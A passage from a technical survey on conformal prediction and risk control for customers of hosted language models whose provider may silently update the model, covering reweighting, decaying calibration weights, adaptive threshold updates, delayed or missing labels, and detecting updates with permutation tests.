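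Like Theorem 1, these results hold on average over calibration sets. In *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits*, Wan, Li and Wu (2025) developed a version that holds with high probability for the user's particular data set.

### Methods for drifting prompts

Most recent work on reweighting for language models addresses drifting prompts and keeps the model fixed. Lin and colleagues calibrated on one subject of an exam benchmark and tested on another, using all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects for each of 16 open models. Ordinary conformal prediction often missed its 90% coverage target, for several models on more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised the median coverage for every model but made the answer sets somewhat larger. However, the weights depend only on the prompts, so they would all be close to 1 after a silent update. Their theoretical explanation of when weighting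 works also assumes that prompts with the same embedding have the same distribution of scores in calibration and in use, which an update can break.

*CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to covering an update. The method splits each response into separate claims and removes those with low factuality scores, so that with high probability no false claim remains. The covariate is the prompt with its response and claims, and Hu and colleagues assume that the truth of the claims given this covariate doesn't change. This assumption can still hold after a change of model, as the section on choosing the covariate explained, although they were considering shifts in the topics of prompts, such as waves of questions about Covid-19.

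CoFact estimates the ratio continuously and without labels. It combines several logistic regressions on features of the text, each covering a different stretch of time, so it can follow both slow and sudden changes. Its guarantee is weaker than Proposition 3. It concerns the average rate of responses with a false claim over many rounds, and the gap between this rate and α approaches zero only as the numbers of rounds and calibration examples grow. The guarantee also requires features that capture what makes a claim false and an upper limit on the true ratio, which an update can easily violate.

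It is unclear how much the weights help in practice, even with a fixed model. In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) weighted past prompts by their similarity to the current one and also adjusted the threshold after each observed loss. The weights gave no consistent gain over simple methods that make the same adjustment but use only recent examples, without similarity weights. This was true even in tests designed in advance to favor the weights. This negative result is useful because similarity weights are much easier to compute than likelihood ratios, so a customer might be tempted to substitute them.

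In *Robust Uncertainty Quantification for Self-Evolving Large Language Models via Continual Domain Pretraining*, Zhou and Cheng are unusual in studying a model that changes, through continued training on new subject areas. However, the difficulty they describe is that test questions come from unknown or shifting areas. The developer in their setting also knows when the model changes.

### A change in the mix of known models

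Reweighting works well for one kind of silent update, a change in how often the provider routes requests to each of several known models. Suppose the provider sent 90% of requests to model A and 10% to model B during calibration, and now sends 60% to A and 40% to B. If the risk is 8% on A and 28% on B, the overall risk rises from 10% to 16%.

The covariate here is the model that answered. The weights are 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67 for A and 0.4/0.1 = 4 for B, and the customer can estimate them by counting how many questions each model answered. If A answered 179 of the calibration questions and B answered 20, the effective sample size is about 99, which is ample for α = 0.10. The old distribution covers the new one because both models answered some calibration questions.

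The customer has to know which model answered each request. Some APIs report this, as when a response object records that Claude Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8. Otherwise the customer needs a classifier to infer it. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, use a classifier for a similar problem, in which the test data mix several known groups in unknown proportions. They estimate which group each input belongs to and weight each group's calibration data by the resulting probabilities. Their model is fixed and their groups are subject areas, but the calculation would be the same if the groups were models.

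The weights also assume that each model still gets the same kind of request. If the provider widens a safety filter, the newly diverted requests may be easier or harder for the fallback model than the prompts it used to get. A model that answered no calibration questions has an infinite weight.

### Label shift and posterior drift

In label shift, the reverse of covariate shift, the label frequencies change but the distribution of the covariate given the label stays the same. The textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues handles it the same way, with the ratio of new to old label frequencies as the weight.

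For an update, this would mean that the model makes more errors but is as confident in its wrong answers, and in its right ones, as before. If the error rate rises from 30% to 45%, every wrong answer has a weight of 1.5. Angelopoulos and colleagues cover weights that depend on the label by multiplying each loss by its weight and replacing B with the largest weighted loss. The condition becomes

(1.5 × number of wrong answers shown + 1.5) / 200 ≤ 0.10,

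which permits 12 displayed errors instead of 19. The customer has to estimate only the new error rate, although 100 labelled answers would determine it only to within about ten percentage points. The assumption is also fragile. The overconfident model has the same error rate as the old one, so its weights are all 1 and the threshold doesn't move.

When the covariate is the prompt, a silent update is exactly posterior drift, because the distribution of prompts stays the same while the distribution of the label given the prompt changes. Wang and Qiao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Under Generalized Covariate Shift with Posterior Drift*, allow both distributions to change but assume that if one example was more likely than another to belong to a class before the shift, it still is afterwards. For an update, this means that if the old model was more likely to get one question wrong than another,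 the new model must be too. Negative flips, where the old model answered correctly and the new one does not, are a reason to doubt this assumption.

The method needs some labelled responses from the new model, which it combines with a larger number of old labelled examples. A customer who had 100 labelled responses from the new model could instead apply the ordinary rule to them alone. That would allow 9 displayed errors and require no assumption about how the two models are related.

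## Giving recent calibration data more weight

Customers of a hosted model usually can't compute likelihood ratios, so a cruder option is to give newer calibration examples more weight than older ones. This requires no knowledge of the new model, but customers have to keep labelling responses while the system is in use so that the calibration set always includes recent ones.

### The weighted rule and its bound

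Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, turned this idea into a rule with a theorem. The customer gives each calibration example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 without looking at the data, and the next request always has weight 1. The threshold λ̂ is the smallest λ for which

[w₁L₁(λ) + … + wₙLₙ(λ) + B] / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1) ≤ α.

If every weight is 1, this is the original rule. Write w̃ᵢ for wᵢ / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1), the example's share of the total weight, and A for the smallest possible loss. The theorem states that

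E[Lₙ₊₁(λ̂)] ≤ α + (B − A)·[w̃₁·TV(Z, Z¹) + … + w̃ₙ·TV(Z, Zⁿ)].

Z is the sequence of n calibration examples followed by the next request. Zⁱ is the same sequence with the next request and the i-th example swapped. If the same model handled both and the examples are independent, swapping them doesn't change the sequence's distribution, so the distance between the distributions of Z and Zⁱ is zero. If the two examples' distributions are a distance t apart, Barber and colleagues show that this distance is at most 2t − t². As with Proposition 4 of the original paper, each entry in Z has to include the response or the loss function.

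Barber and colleagues proved this bound for coverage, and the averaged bound in an earlier section is their result with equal weights. Farinhas and colleagues extended it to graded losses. If nothing has changed, every distance is zero and both versions guarantee a risk of at most α whatever weights the customer chose, which likelihood-ratio weighting does not.

### How the proof avoids exchangeability

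In the proof of Theorem 1, exchangeability makes the next request equally likely to be any member of the pool, which contains the calibration examples and the request itself. Farinhas and colleagues introduce that randomness themselves instead of getting it from exchangeability.

1. Draw a position K at random, with probability w̃ᵢ for position i and the remaining probability for the last position. Swap the next request with the example at K. This happens only in the proof, not in the customer's system.
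2. Let λ* be the smallest threshold at which the weighted average of all n + 1 losses in the swapped sequence is at most α. It is never larger than λ̂. The swap gives the next request the weight w_K and raises the weight of example K to 1. Together these add at most B to the weighted sum, and the rule for λ̂ already includes an extra B.
3. The next request's loss at λ̂ is therefore no higher than its loss at λ*. In the swapped sequence, that is the loss at position K.
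4. Now put the original sequence back in place of the swapped one. For each i, this changes the expected loss at position i by at most (B − A)·TV(Z, Zⁱ).
5. In the original sequence, the loss at a position drawn with these probabilities is, on average, the weighted average of all n + 1 losses. The definition of λ* keeps that at or below α.

Exchangeability would make step 4 free. Without it, the bound charges for each swap in proportion to the example's weight.

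### The first request after an update

Suppose the provider replaces the model just after the customer labels the last calibration example. Every calibration example then comes from the old model, and every swap has the same distance D. For a loss between 0 and 1, the excess in the bound is D·W/(W + 1), where W is the sum of the weights. For a given W, the excess is the same however the weight is divided among the examples.

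Lowering all the weights together shrinks the excess, but it also raises the term B/(W + 1) in the rule. At α = 0.10, W must be at least 9, or the system withholds everything. At W = 9 the excess is 0.9·D, compared with 0.995·D for 199 examples of weight 1, so the excess falls by only about a tenth before the system reaches that point. With the overconfident model from earlier sections, the risk doesn't fall even that much, and stays at 30% until the system withholds everything.

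Barber and colleagues note that setting every weight to zero gives a coverage gap of zero but a prediction set that contains every possible answer. They also write that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the next point comes from a distribution that doesn't resemble the old data at all.

### Waiting for new examples

The weights become useful once the customer has labelled some of the new model's responses. Let the newest example have weight ρ, the one before it ρ², and so on, for some ρ below 1. Before weighting, a swap with any of the k examples from the new model adds 0 to the bound on the excess, and a swap with an older example adds at most 1. The excess is therefore at most the older examples' share of the total weight, which Barber and colleagues bound by ρᵏ.

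With a smaller ρ, data from the old model loses influence sooner, but there is less data to calibrate on. With a long history, the correction term B/(W + 1) is about 1 − ρ, and it is subtracted from the customer's target.

| ρ | New examples needed for an excess below 0.01 | Correction term | Left for weighted errors at α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 459 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.98 | 228 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
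| 0.95 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 44 | 0.10 | 0 |

With ρ = 0.90, the customer needs only 44 new labelled examples, but a 10% target then allows no weighted error. With any finite history, the correction is very slightly above 0.10, so the system withholds everything. With ρ = 0.95, the newest example holds nearly 5% of the weight, so one recent displayed error uses up almost the whole allowance. A 10% target therefore needs a ρ close to 0.99. With ρ = 0.99, the customer needs 459 new labelled examples, and one who labels one request in twenty would serve about 9,180 requests before collecting them.

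The bound assumes the worst about the update, and the risk usually recovers sooner. With the overconfident model from earlier and 199 old examples in the calibration set, the system keeps showing every wrong answer until about 30 new labels have arrived if ρ = 0.99, or about 95 if the weights are equal. The table gives the approximate risk after that, averaged over calibration sets.

| New labelled examples | Equal weights | ρ = 0.99 | Old examples dropped |
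|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28% | 14% | 10% |
| 200 | 20% | 11% | 10% |
| 459 | 14% | 9% | 10% |

The last column is for a customer who knows when the update happened and applies the ordinary rule only to the new examples, which leaves no excess. Decaying weights are therefore mainly useful to customers who don't know the update date.

These weights also suit a staged rollout. If the distance from the current distribution grows by at most ε with each step back in time, Barber and colleagues bound the excess by 2ε/(1 − ρ). If an update with a total distance of 0.30 is spread evenly over 3,000 labelled requests, ε is 0.0001, and with ρ = 0.99 the excess is at most 0.02.

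### Choosing the weights

Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift*, object that Barber and colleagues offer no principled way to choose the weights. Farinhas and colleagues propose one. Minimizing the excess alone would set every weight to zero, so they subtract β times the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly the total is spread. The best weights are then proportional to exp(−(B − A)·TV(Z, Zⁱ)/β). The published solution multiplies by β, but dividing by β is correct for the stated objective. If the distance TV(Z, Zⁱ) grows in proportion to age, this formula gives exactly the decay ρ to the power of age.

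A sudden update calls for weights with a different shape. All examples from the new model are at distance zero and all old ones are at the same distance D, so the formula gives every new example full weight and every old one the same lower weight. To apply it, the customer needs to know the date of the update and still has to choose β, which is no easier than choosing ρ.

Another option is a sliding window, which gives the most recent examples weight 1 and the rest weight 0. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) lists it as a simpler version of the same scheme and calls exponential decay the most common choice. A window of 199 examples is a fair comparison for ρ = 0.99 with a long history, because the two have the same effective sample size. In the worst case, where each swap with an old example counts as 1, decay gives the smaller excess for about the first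 160 new examples. After that, the window gives the smaller excess. After 199 new examples, the window contains no old ones, while decay still leaves an excess of about 0.13.

### Experiments with sudden changes

Farinhas and colleagues tested the rule on a synthetic series of 2,000 points, each with up to ten labels to predict. The relationship between inputs and labels changed abruptly at steps 500 and 1,500. The loss was the share of true labels missing from the predicted set, with a target of 0.20, and the decaying weights used ρ = 0.99. Averaged over ten trials, the loss was 0.246 with equal weights and 0.196 with decaying ones. Without the changes, the averages were 0.191 and 0.181, so the changes added about 0.055 with equal weights and 0.015 with decaying ones. The 0.196 average meets the target, but it combines the higher losses after each change with the lower losses of long stable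 periods. With gradual drift instead of sudden changes, the averages were 0.225 with equal weights and 0.182 with decaying ones.

These results overstate how well the method defends against silent updates, because the researchers refitted their classifier at every step. Its predictions therefore improved as new data came in after each change. A customer can't refit a hosted model and can only move the threshold.

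The simulation by Barber and colleagues, on which this one was based, shows how much the refitting matters. Their task was to predict a number, with a target coverage of 0.90 and changes at the same two steps. Equal weights gave an average coverage of 0.835. Decaying weights in the calibration raised it to 0.884 but widened the average interval from 5.99 to 6.83. Fitting the regression model with more weight on recent data as well raised coverage to 0.906 and narrowed the average interval to 4.13.

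*Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler, 2026) reports a similar result from much the same design. With a regression model that retained old data, decaying weights reached a coverage of 0.891, but the intervals were 72% wider than those of a computationally heavy reference method that refits the model for every candidate answer. In the running example, a wider interval corresponds to a higher rate of "I don't know". If an update makes the model worse, new weights can bring the risk back down only by making the system withhold more answers.

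Farinhas and colleagues also tried weights based on similarity between questions. On a question-answering dataset with 2,500 calibration questions and a target risk of 0.30, the risk was 0.30 both with and without the weights, and the weights reduced the average number of candidate answers returned from 24.6 to 23.0. They split the data at random, so this experiment contained no shift. Weights based on prompts also can't correct for a model update.

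### When the update date is known or estimated

*Announced Breaks Separate Conformal Reliability from Frequency Calibration* (Li, 2026) studies how much it helps to know the date of a change. Its method discards all older scores at an announced change and computes each new interval from the n scores since then. For independent scores, the gap between coverage and its target shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, and Li proves that no method can beat that rate in the worst case. After a large simulated change, coverage at the 50th forecast was off by 0.035 on average, compared with 0.052 for the best of five methods that weren't given the date.

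Restarting helped less on real data, where the changes were smaller. It beat only two of the five methods after an electricity market reform and none of them after central bank decisions. Restarting when nothing has changed also discards useful data. With 1,000 earlier scores and 50 new ones, it can multiply the error in the interval's width by roughly √(1,050/50), or 4.6. A customer who reads about a minor update in a changelog should therefore hesitate before discarding all the earlier scores.

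A silent update has no announced date, so the customer has to estimate one. If the estimate comes from the calibration losses, the weights depend on the data and the theorem no longer applies as stated. Suppose nothing has changed, and the model still gets 30% of questions wrong. A customer scanning the record finds 30 consecutive answers with only two errors, concludes that the provider has improved the model, and discards all earlier data. The rule permits two displayed errors among 30 examples, so the system now shows every answer, and the risk is 30%. Any given run of 30 answers has only about a 0.2% chance of being this good, but a search through thousands of answers will probably find one.

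Barber and colleagues give a modified bound for weights that depend on the data. It replaces each TV(Z, Zⁱ) with the distance between the two sequences' distributions *given the weights*, averaged over the possible weights. In the lucky run example, the customer kept the 30 examples because they had so few errors, so those distances are large even though the model never changed. The modified bound is correct but hard to use, since nobody knows the conditional distances. Weights based only on the prompts are easier to handle. Opoku and Banahene prove a bound of this form that holds conditional on the prompts, if the scores are independent given the prompts.

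The customer can avoid the problem by estimating the date from separate data, such as a changelog entry or a set of test requests that never enter the calibration set. Barber and colleagues did something similar when they predicted votes in the 2020 US election with weights based only on 2016 county data, which they could treat as fixed.

The estimated cutoff can still be wrong, and it is safer to cut too late than too early. Suppose 60 calibration examples come from the new model. If the cutoff is six examples too early, six of the 66 examples kept come from the old model, and the risk can exceed its target by up to 6/67, or about 0.09. If the cutoff is six examples too late, 54 new examples remain and the risk does not exceed its target, but the number of permitted errors falls from five to four.

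Knowing the latest plausible date of the change would therefore help. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) constructs a set of plausible dates after an alarm, without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. If the alarm was not false, the set contains the true date with a chosen probability. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) explains why this condition is unavoidable. A detector that would eventually sound an alarm even without a change sometimes sounds it before the change has happened, and then no date before the alarm can be correct.

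Other methods choose how far back to look without separately estimating when the model changed. Han and colleagues compare the threshold from each possible window with the data in shorter, more recent windows, then pick the window with the smallest estimated sum of bias and random error. They prove that, after a sudden change, this works about as well as knowing the date of the change, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Those factors matter at realistic sample sizes. Even for a known window of 459 examples, all from the new model, their bound on the coverage error is about 0.07 at 90% confidence, which is most of a 10% target.

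In *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) restart the calibration set whenever recent coverage strays too far from its target. Their guarantee limits the total coverage error over T requests, but not the risk of any single request. For N sudden changes at unknown times, the total grows like √((N + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can do substantially better. But the alarm threshold in their theorem is so high that, at a 90% target, a customer starting from scratch could not get an alarm before about the 17,000th labelled request, even if every prediction set missed the right answer.

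## Adjusting the threshold after each observed loss

A customer who learns the outcome of each request can correct the threshold without knowing whether the provider has changed the model. The system becomes more cautious after an error and slightly less cautious after a request without one. The resulting bound on the error rate doesn't require exchangeability, so it holds through any number of silent updates. But it applies only to the average over time, and a nearly useless system can meet it.

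### The update rule and its bound

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the fixed target with a working level αₜ. At request t, the customer applies the ordinary rule with αₜ in place of α. Let errₜ be 1 if an error occurs and 0 otherwise. The next working level is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, an error lowers the level by 0.045 and a request without an error raises it by 0.005, so nine good requests cancel one error.

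For prediction sets, the average error over the first T requests then differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT).

The proof has three steps.

1. The working level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer, so no error can occur and the level must rise. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so an error is certain and the level must fall. A single step is always smaller than γ, so the level can't overshoot either end by more than that.
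2. Adding up all the updates gives αₜ₊₁ = α₁ + γ(αT − number of errors) at t = T.
3. The gap between the average error and α is therefore the distance between the first and last working levels, divided by γT. By step 1, that distance is at most max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ.

With a starting value of α₁ = 0.10, the average error over 1,000 labelled requests is within 0.95/50 = 0.019 of the target. The proof uses no probability, so the bound holds for any sequence of scores, whichever models produced them.

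Only the upper half of the bound holds in the running example, because showing every answer doesn't guarantee an error. With an accurate model, the average can stay well below α. But the upper half is tighter, because the level starts only 0.10 above zero. At most αT + (α₁ + γ)/γ displayed answers are wrong, or 103 in 1,000 requests.

An accurate model can also cause the level to rise too far, which control engineers call windup. If the model is wrong on 5% of requests, the level rises by 0.0025 per request on average and reaches about 5.1 after 2,000 requests. If the provider then replaces the model with one that is always wrong and always confident, the system will show 114 wrong answers in a row before it stops. The customer can prevent this by capping the level. With a cap of 0.20, the system would stop after five wrong answers. The upper half of the bound still holds, because a cap can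 only lower the level.

### An average over time

Unlike Theorem 1, the bound of Gibbs and Candès applies to the customer's actual record of errors, so it corrects for an unlucky calibration set. In exchange, it gives no limit on the risk of any particular request, and the customer has to keep obtaining labels. (A withheld answer has zero loss whether or not it was right, so in the running example the basic rule needs labels only for the answers shown.)

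Liang and colleagues point out that prediction sets can also have the right long-run coverage while ignoring the data completely. For example, a method could achieve 90% coverage by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time.

The rule does better than this in practice. Gibbs and Candès replayed county vote predictions from the 2020 US presidential election, with the counties ordered by time zone. Coverage dropped well below 90% with a fixed level when the time zone changed, but stayed near 90% throughout with the adaptive level.

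### When every displayed answer is wrong

Suppose an update makes every answer wrong but raises every confidence score above the old model's highest. The customer keeps the original 199 calibration examples and uses α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05.

The working level starts at 0.10. Three displayed errors lower it to 0.055, 0.010, and then −0.035, at which point the system stops answering. Each withheld answer raises the level by 0.005. After eight of them, the level is 0.005, the lowest at which 199 examples allow any answer to be shown. The system shows the next answer, which is wrong, and the level falls to −0.040. It then withholds nine answers, shows another wrong one, and repeats this cycle indefinitely.

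Over 1,000 requests, the system shows 102 answers and withholds 898. The average error over all requests is 0.102, which is within the bound, even though every answer shown to users is wrong. The rule still limits the damage, since a fixed threshold would have let all 1,000 wrong answers through.

The milder overconfident model from earlier sections, which gets 30% of questions wrong, causes a similar problem. All its confidences are above the old calibration scores, so the system shows every answer when the level is at least 0.005 and none when it is lower. To keep displayed errors at 10%, the system has to answer about a third of requests, selected by arrival time rather than confidence, so it does no better than it would with an uninformative confidence score. To make the score useful again, the customer has to calibrate on recent responses or adjust the threshold directly.

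### Rolling risk control

Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*, extended the method to graded losses. Their rolling risk control adjusts a calibration parameter, which can be the threshold itself:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(Lₜ − α),

where Lₜ is the loss on request t. If a model fills in a form and gets 30% of the fields wrong, the loss is 0.30, and with γ = 0.05 the threshold rises by 0.01.

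The proof follows the same three steps and assumes that the loss is below α whenever λ is above some value M, and above α whenever λ is below some value m. If the loss is always between −B and B, the average loss over T requests is within (M − m + 4γB)/(γT) of α. For thresholds from 0 to 1, B = 1, γ = 0.05 and T = 1,000, this bound is 0.024. As in the running example, only the upper bound on the average loss holds if a response can be perfect at the least cautious setting.

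Unlike the original conformal risk control, this method doesn't require the loss to be monotone between the two extremes. It can therefore be adapted to the selective error rate by counting a withheld answer as a loss of α, as in the first section. This loss doesn't quite meet Feldman and colleagues' condition, which requires a loss below α at the most cautious settings. The upper half of the bound still holds, but the threshold no longer moves when the system withholds an answer.

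In the worst case above, a system that starts at λ = 0.6 shows nine wrong answers, which push the threshold above 1, and then never answers again. For a customer who needs every released answer to be reliable, stopping is better than showing a wrong answer every ten requests. Someone then has to restart the system by hand, ideally after recalibrating it.

### Choosing the step size

With a large step size, the threshold adapts quickly to a model update but is unstable while the model stays the same. With γ = 0.05, a single ordinary error lowers the level from 0.10 to 0.055, which reduces the number of wrong answers permitted on the calibration set from 19 to 10. With γ = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, that number falls only to 18.

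| Step size γ | Bound for sets after 1,000 requests | Upper half, running example | Errors in a row before the system stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.181 | 0.021 | 22 |
| 0.02 | 0.046 | 0.006 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.003 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 2 |

Gibbs and Candès also studied the risk at a single request, assuming a fixed calibration set and an environment that changes according to a stable random process. Their bound is lowest when γ = √(2D), where D is the average change per request in the ideal working level. If an update every 10,000 requests moves the ideal level by 0.05, D is 0.000005 and γ should be about 0.003. With that γ, and if the risk changes no faster than the working level, the theorem guarantees only that the root-mean-square gap between risk and target is at most about 0.056, which is more than half the target. The customer also doesn't know D, and so can't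 calculate this γ.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) proposes dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI). DtACI runs several copies of the update in parallel, each with a different step size (from 0.001 to 0.128 in the paper's experiments), and averages their levels, giving more weight to copies that have done well recently. It scores each copy by how far its level was from the highest level that would have avoided an error. For α = 0.10, the penalty is nine times as heavy for a level that was too high as for one that was equally far too low. In simulations with sudden jumps, DtACI increased its step size soon after the jumps became larger, while an earlier method that gave old and recent performance similar weight adapted more slowly.

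DtACI's theory is less reassuring at realistic sample sizes. The theorem bounds the average excess penalty over any interval of a given length, which is the local control a customer wants after an update. But with eight copies, an interval of 500 requests and no shift, the bound is about 0.73, while the penalty can never exceed 0.9. The theorem also requires the largest step size to be above 1, far larger than those in the experiments. With constant settings, the long-run error rate can differ slightly from α, although Gibbs and Candès found the difference too small to matter in their examples.

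DtACI also needs more labels. The customer has to know whether a withheld answer was right, because a copy with a higher level might have shown it.

### Adding prompt similarity to the update

In PromptShift-CRC, Opoku and Banahene combine the update of Gibbs and Candès with the similarity weights mentioned earlier, which they compute from sentence embeddings of the prompts. When the current prompt is unlike past prompts, a gate shifts weight towards the most recent ones.

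The method sets an upper limit on each response's risk score, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. An error occurs when the score exceeds the limit, and lower limits are more informative. Opoku and Banahene used five synthetic streams, with 30 random seeds each, and three streams of real model outputs. A small Qwen model answered 2,565 exam questions from MMLU and 817 from TruthfulQA. GPT-2 continued 4,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and a classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. They ordered the real streams by features such as subject or the prompt's toxicity, not by the model's output.

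The table gives averages over the synthetic streams, with a target error rate of 0.10. The third column covers the 150 requests after each sudden change.

| Method | Coverage | Error rate after a change | Average limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed calibration set | 0.334 | 0.802 | 0.450 |
| Recent window, no update | 0.854 | 0.311 | 0.758 |
| PromptShift-CRC without the update | 0.879 | 0.214 | 0.762 |
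| PromptShift-CRC | 0.901 | 0.090 | 0.760 |
| Update with a short recent window | 0.901 | 0.088 | 0.764 |
| DtACI | 0.909 | 0.079 | 0.741 |

The threshold update provides the long-run control. The three-step proof works for any weights, so badly chosen weights give the same long-run bound as good ones. The weights can affect only the error rate over shorter periods and how informative the limits are.

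They had little effect on these either. Opoku and Banahene ran the plain update with five window lengths and plotted the error rate after a change against the average limit. Averaged over the streams in each setting, PromptShift-CRC's error rate was within 0.0055 of this curve at the same average limit. DtACI did as well or better in most settings. On MMLU ordered by subject category, DtACI's error rate was 0.0084 below the curve, while PromptShift-CRC's was 0.0007 below.

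A prompt's topic is a poor guide to its risk. The similarity weights were also nearly uniform on the real streams. On the toxicity stream, they gave 768 past prompts an effective sample size of 727. Sharper weights didn't consistently help. The main advantage of PromptShift-CRC was that it avoided the worst choice of window. The shortest window was best on the synthetic streams and the longest was best on the toxicity stream, which a customer wouldn't know in advance.

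Localized adaptive risk control, developed by Zecchin and Simeone, instead lets the threshold vary with the features of the prompt. Opoku and Banahene tested it with its default settings, and its error rate on the synthetic streams was 0.018 to 0.036 above the curve. Its results on real outputs were mixed.

None of these streams included a change of model. Opoku and Banahene's long-run bound would still hold after a silent update, but not their bounds for individual requests, which depend on the same prompt always having the same distribution of risk. Those bounds are weak even for a fixed model. At the method's effective sample size on MMLU, the allowance for sampling error in one of them is about 0.115, which is larger than the target.

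### Late labels

The basic rule assumes the customer learns each outcome before the next request, which rarely happens when people do the labelling. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyzes a version in which each outcome adjusts the level for the request τ places later. With τ = 20, requests 1, 21, 41 and so on form one sequence, requests 2, 22, 42 and so on form another, and each of the 20 sequences has its own working level.

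The long-run bound is then τ times as large. With τ = 20, it is 0.38 after 1,000 requests and reaches 0.019 after 20,000. In the worst case above, three errors must occur in each of the 20 sequences, so the system shows 60 wrong answers before it stops.

The customer could instead keep one level for all requests and adjust it as labels arrive. In the same worst case, the system stops after 22 wrong answers, but 19 more bad labels have yet to arrive, and they push the level down to −0.89. The system then needs 179 requests without an error before it can answer again. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) describes this overshoot, which occurs because several predictions go out before the effect of an update is visible. When the labels for one day's requests arrive in batches, its method scales each adjustment by the batch's share of that day's requests,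 so the whole day counts as one full step.

### Missing labels

Most customers can label only some of their traffic. If a customer labels a random sample of requests and updates the level only on those, the bound applies directly to the labelled requests and, on average, to the rest. If one request in twenty is labelled, the expected number of errors exceeds αT by at most 60, compared with 3 when every request is labelled.

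The random choice must not depend on whether the system showed the answer. A withheld answer's loss is known to be zero without a label. But if the system raises the level after every withheld answer while only one in twenty displayed errors lowers it, the level recovers far too quickly and the true error rate ends up above the target.

User complaints are also a risky substitute for labels. If users report half of the displayed errors and the customer counts every other request as a success, the rule holds the reported error rate at 10% while the true rate is 20%. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) studies updates based on unreliable reports of this kind. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers a customer who can track only a limited number of pending outcomes and so loses some. Its method chooses which requests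 to track, and for how long, together with the prediction sets.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for the case where the customer never learns the outcome of any prediction the system releases. For each request, the system either returns a prediction set or gets the right answer, for example from a human expert. It chooses at random which requests to get answers for, and uses those answers to estimate how well every candidate threshold would have done. Over T requests, it gets answers for a share T^(−1/3) of them, and expected coverage falls short of the chosen level by at most a multiple of T^(−1/3).

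This guarantee also holds through silent updates, as long as the provider's changes don't depend on the system's random choices. But it takes a lot of traffic to become useful. With eleven candidate thresholds, Skalse and colleagues' bound limits the shortfall to 0.41 over 1,000 requests and 0.041 over a million. The million requests would require about 10,000 expert answers.

### The cost of a tight long-run average

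If the model never changes, updating the threshold works less well than keeping a well-calibrated one fixed. A fixed threshold with a true risk of exactly 10% gives an average of 100 errors in 1,000 requests, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. Over 100,000 requests, the standard deviation is about 95. For prediction sets with γ = 0.05, the adaptive rule keeps the total number of errors within 19 of its target however long it runs. It can do so only by reacting to chance variation, which makes it too cautious after a run of errors and too lenient after a run of successes.

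Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out how much of this instability is unavoidable. They consider rules that keep the average error within κT^(−β) of its target on every possible sequence, where κ is a constant and a larger β means tighter control. For data drawn independently from one distribution, they measure how far the risk at each request, given the past data, strays from α.

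Ordinary conformal prediction accumulates a deviation of order √T over T requests. Gui and colleagues prove that a rule can match this rate while meeting the long-run constraint if β is at most 1/2. For larger β, the total deviation must grow at least as fast as T^β. The basic adaptive rule has β = 1, so its deviation per request doesn't shrink as T grows.

One remedy is to reduce the step size over time, in proportion to t^(−(1−β)). This weakens the long-run constraint, and the total deviation, of order T^((1+β)/2), is still larger than necessary. The threshold also adjusts slowly after a late model update, because the step size has become small. With β = 0.4, the step size at the 10,000th request is only 0.4% of its initial value.

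Gui and colleagues reach the best possible rate by running ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when the next error could break the long-run constraint. This suits a provider that rarely changes its models, but the allowance for excess errors that keeps the threshold stable also delays the response to an update. With β = 1/2 and κ = 1, the constraint allows 100 excess errors by the 10,000th request. If the error count was on target when the provider changed the model, about 100 excess errors could accumulate before the override begins.

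## Detecting an update from the model's outputs

Testing the model's outputs requires no labels, unlike correcting the threshold after each loss, which requires a steady supply of them. The customer sends the same prompts before and after some date and uses a two-sample test to check whether the two sets of responses come from the same distribution. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, points out that confirming which model an endpoint serves requires reference weights. The customer doesn't have these for a closed model, so they can only compare the endpoint's current responses with its earlier ones.

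The customer therefore has to collect the earlier responses before the update. The best day to collect them is the day of calibration, because the guarantee applies to the model that answered the calibration questions.

### Permutation tests, false alarms and power

Suppose the customer runs a permutation test on ten responses from before the date and ten from after it, using a statistic S that measures how different the two groups are.

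1. Compute S for the two real groups.
2. Pool the 20 responses, shuffle them, split them into two new groups of ten, and compute S again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as it was for the real groups.
4. Conclude that the model has changed if the p-value is below a chosen level, such as 0.05.

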